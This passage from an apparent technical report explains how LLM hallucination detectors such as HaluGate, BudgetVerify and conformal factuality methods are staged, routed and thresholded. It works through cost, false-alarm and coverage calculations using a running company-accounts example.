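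3. An entailment model compares each marked part with the source. It removes the mark if the source does support that part, and otherwise labels it as contradicted or unsupported.

The operator can have HaluGate block the answer, add a warning to it, pass the warning to other software, or just record the result.

The developers report that a full check adds 76 to 162 ms. The lower figure is the sum of the components' median times and the higher one is the sum of their 99th percentiles, so neither is a measured time for the whole check. Checks also take longer when the source text is longer. According to the same post, the detector alone needs about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens and 365 ms for 16,000, so checking an answer against a full set of company accounts could easily take more than 162 ms.

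The launch post gives no accuracy figure for the three stages together. The detector misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its marks are wrong, for a combined score (F1) of 59%. The entailment model can remove wrong marks but can't recover errors the detector missed. If the classifier passed on 96% of the requests that need checking, the detector caught 55% of the errors in them, and the entailment model kept 95% of those, HaluGate would catch about half of all errors (0.96 × 0.55 × 0.95).

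When there is no source text, HaluGate runs only the classifier and marks the answer as unverified. This warns the reader but doesn't show which statements are wrong. The original version takes its source text from tools the model has called, such as a database search. The version in *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses text supplied by the user. With the Norvane accounts as source text, HaluGate could catch the $5.0m figure, but it would probably miss the error about Lindqvist and couldn't establish Moreau's nationality.

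For the average cost per request, Liu and colleagues give the formula

cost = *C*₁ + *p* × (*C*₂ + *j* × *C*₃)

where *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ are the costs of the three stages, *p* is the share of requests that need checking, and *j* is the average number of marked parts. With the median times from the launch post, *p* = 0.5 and *j* = 1, the average is 12 + 0.5 × (45 + 18) = 43.5 ms. Without the classifier it would be 63 ms, so the saving is about 31%. It is less than half because every request has to go through the classifier, although the delay is smaller if the classifier runs alongside other tasks.

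Liu and colleagues report that 40% to 60% of requests need no checking. According to the launch post, the share is about 35% and the efficiency gain is 72.2%. That gain is hard to explain, since skipping 35% of requests would save at most 35% of the detection work if all requests took the same amount of work to check.

### Tests of other staged and routed systems

A system can also learn how much checking an answer needs. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, tested this on FinQA, a set of questions about company financial reports. Their router sends each answer to one of three options:

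- no check;
- a light check that looks for obvious slips and otherwise keeps the answer;
- a full check that solves the problem again without seeing the answer, uses a calculator, and then compares the results.

The light check would probably accept Norvane's 25% growth, because it relies mainly on the figures the model gives for its calculation. The full check goes back to the report, so it could find the $4.2m.

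To train the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three options on the training questions and picked the one with the highest value of

correctness − *λ* × cost

where correctness is 1 or 0 and a larger *λ* puts more weight on saving tokens. The router learned to predict this choice from features such as the number of periods in the question and the model's stated confidence. On 1,147 test questions and six models, including GPT-5.4, routing generally gave better accuracy than applying the light check to everything, and came close to the full check's accuracy with fewer tokens. It sometimes beat the full check, possibly because that check can change answers that were already right.

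The size of the advantage is uncertain. For each model, Jenq and Shen trained four types of router, each with 26 values of *λ*, then took the best test accuracy at each cost. Some of these 104 routers will look good by chance.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, reports a less favourable trade-off for routing between detectors. On 600 answers from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, routing reduced the cost by a factor of about 1.7 compared with always using the best detector, while the AUROC fell from 0.688 to an estimated 0.634. That estimate is just the average of three detectors' AUROCs, weighted by how many answers each would receive:

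0.40 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.35 × 0.688 ≈ 0.634

Cherif calls this an upper bound, but the combined system's AUROC also depends on how one detector's scores compare with another's, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) used a very low-compute score to choose which answers to send to a compute-heavy detector. On the FRANK dataset, sending 10% of the answers to the detector kept most of its accuracy. The paper also reports that the score is about 100,000 times as fast as slower methods, but it estimated the slower methods' times instead of measuring them.

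### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. In 1,000 answers with 50 hallucinations, it raises 135 alarms, of which 40 are correct and 95 are false. About 70% of the alarms are therefore false, and the detector still misses ten hallucinations. The share of false alarms would be smaller if the model made more errors, as in the earlier comparison of Claude Fable 5.1 with Gemini 4 Carbon.

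Adding checks for other sources raises the number of false alarms. If four independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of correct answers, together they flag about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 176 of the 950 correct answers. The total would be lower if the checks tended to flag the same answers, but it couldn't fall below 5%.

The system could require at least two of the four checks to agree, which would cut the false-alarm rate to about 1.4%. But it would then miss errors that only one check can detect. For example, if only the company register shows that Lindqvist has left, the system would still accept her name.

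Routing avoids much of this problem by sending each claim only to the check it needs. In the longer Norvane briefing, running all four checks on every claim would wrongly flag about seven of the 36 correct claims, while routing would wrongly flag about two. The chance of at least one false alarm would still be 84% (1 − 0.95³⁶), so the system should deal with each flagged claim separately instead of blocking the whole briefing.

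A second check can also review the alarms. If it kept 90% of the 40 correct alarms and dismissed 80% of the 95 false ones, 36 correct and 19 false alarms would remain. About 65% of warnings would then be correct, and the second check would run on 135 answers instead of 1,000.

*MAM-AI* (2026) used this approach to audit a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Only 36% to 57% of the first detector's alarms were correct, partly because it flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then reread every flagged answer and kept only contradictions and unsupported additions. According to the paper, the audit and the system share no blind spots because their models come from different families. That claim is too strong, because models from different developers often make the same errors. GPT-5 also never saw the answers that the first detector had passed.

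A system can also seem reliable because it sends nearly everything to a person. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* therefore recommends testing the whole system, including how much work it creates for people.

### Choosing a threshold

If a detector's score is a well-calibrated probability of error, the best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Flagging an answer is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

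cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

If a missed error costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

Many scores aren't calibrated well enough for this. Developers often tune the threshold on labelled answers instead, but that threshold may not work on other data. Cherif tuned thresholds on science questions, where 93% of answers were wrong, and applied them to commonsense questions, where 2.5% were wrong. The average F1 score was 0.06, hardly better than the 0.05 from flagging every answer.

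Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that bounds an error rate. To limit false alarms to 5%, a developer could score 99 correct answers, sort the scores, and flag new answers that score above the 95th lowest. If a new correct answer comes from the same distribution as those 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them, so the system has at most a 5% chance of flagging it. To guarantee instead that the detector catches a certain share of errors, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) sets the threshold using only hallucinated answers.

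Several detectors can share one limit on false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) converts each score into a *p*-value, roughly the share of correct answers that score at least as high. It sorts the *p*-values and compares each with its own threshold. The method is based on a standard procedure in which four detectors with a 5% limit get thresholds of 1.25%, 2.5%, 3.75% and 5%, from the smallest *p*-value to the largest. Very strong evidence from one detector or weaker evidence from several can therefore trigger an alarm.

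Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use the same principle to remove doubtful claims. A simple version with 99 labelled answers works like this:

1. In each answer, find the false claim in which the system had the most confidence, and record that confidence.
2. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th lowest as the threshold.
3. Delete every claim in a new answer whose confidence is not above the threshold.

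At least 90% of new answers should then contain no false claims. With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct biographies from 30% to 80% and the share of correct solutions to math problems from 75% to 95%, while keeping most of the claims.

The guarantee applies to the average over all answers, so a method can meet it and still do badly on one source of error. It also depends on new answers resembling the labelled ones. When Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from other models, factuality sometimes fell below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples brought factuality back to the target, but many more answers then lost all their claims. An empty answer counts as factual, so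 a system can meet its target without telling the user anything.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on the damage in a different setting, and the same reasoning applies here. If the guaranteed probability is 1 − *α* and the distribution changes by *ρ*, the probability is still at least

1 − *α* − *ρ*

where *ρ* is the largest change in the probability of any event. Suppose 90% of the labelled hallucinations are invented facts and 10% are stale answers. The threshold catches 88% of the invented facts and 8% of the stale answers, which is 80% overall. If users' questions then produce equal numbers of each, it catches only 48%. The mix has changed by 0.4, so the formula guarantees just 40%.

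A separate threshold for each kind of error would protect the guarantee against a change in the mix of errors, but the system can't identify which errors come from outdated information when it sets the thresholds. It could set a separate threshold for claims about office holders. But if its detector has no information from after an office holder changed, outdated names get the same scores as current ones, and catching 80% of them means also flagging about 80% of the correct names.
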